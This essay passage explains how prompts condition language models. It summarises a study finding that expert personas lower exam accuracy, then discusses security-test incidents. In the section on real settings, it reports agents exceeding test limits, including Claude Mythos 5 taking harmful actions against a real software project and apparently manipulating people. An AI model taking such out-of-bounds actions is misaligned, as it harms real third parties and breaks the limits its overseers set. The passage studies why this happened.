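Early GPT-3 users expected an expert persona to make correct answers more likely, as in the anecdote about the super-smart AI. Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested this on six post-trained open models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026). Accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest.

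On open-ended tasks, which another language model scored out of 10, expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for math. One question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. A Mistral model correctly answered 35/36 with no persona, but miscounted the outcomes with a math expert persona.

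Personas changed the models' style and caution. A model given a writing expert persona and asked to draft an email to a supervisor added a subject line and a list of specific questions. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

The GPT-3 users' reasoning may have been right for GPT-3, which had no default speaker. The "Professor Smith" prompt, for example, made answers to TruthfulQA questions more truthful. A chat model already answers as a knowledgeable assistant, so calling it an expert adds little evidence about who is speaking.

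This would explain why expert personas don't help, but not why they do harm. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. On the conditioning view, a long introduction of a brilliant expert might also be evidence that the text is fiction or advertising, where such introductions are common and the writer doesn't have to know the answer. That would fit the greater harm from longer descriptions, but so would distraction by irrelevant text.

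The pattern was different for the two of the six models that had learned from a reasoning model's worked solutions. Every persona, whatever its field, improved their scores for reasoning, coding and science. In these two models, the extra text seems to have mattered more than the expertise it described. To test the GPT-3 users' idea properly, researchers would need to run the same prompts on base models and add a control text of the same length that describes no expert.

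Other studies cited by Hu and colleagues also had mixed results. Some found better reasoning with expert personas, but one found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

### When the setting is real

A prompt can describe a setting as well as a character. A model that treats a test as a story might do things it wouldn't do if it treated the consequences as real. Several incidents in security testing are relevant to whether this happens.

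Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally limit such work. The prompt gave Claude evidence that the setting was fictional, so the conditioning view predicts that it would act accordingly. But a human tester given the same false briefing might well have done the same, so these incidents don't show that Claude confuses reality with fiction.

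Some tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also affected real people. In July 2026, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including harmful actions against a real software project. Most of the 19 came from a sustained effort by one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often agents exceed test limits.

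Mythos 5 may have treated the test as a story and the people in it as characters, but the task itself may also have led the model to act this way. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this led the models to make more creative and transgressive attempts. The testers also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they thought models with alignment training might not need that instruction. On this explanation, the model was trying to finish the task and might have acted the same way whether or not it treated the people as real.

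One way to separate the two explanations is to rerun the scenario and tell the model that the people are real. If it then behaved better, it had probably been treating them as fictional. If nothing changed, the pressure of the task would look like the better explanation, but the model might also not have believed what it was told. As in the example of the research project that somebody reported as a success, the prompt shows only that somebody wrote the claim, and fiction can include the same claim about its characters.
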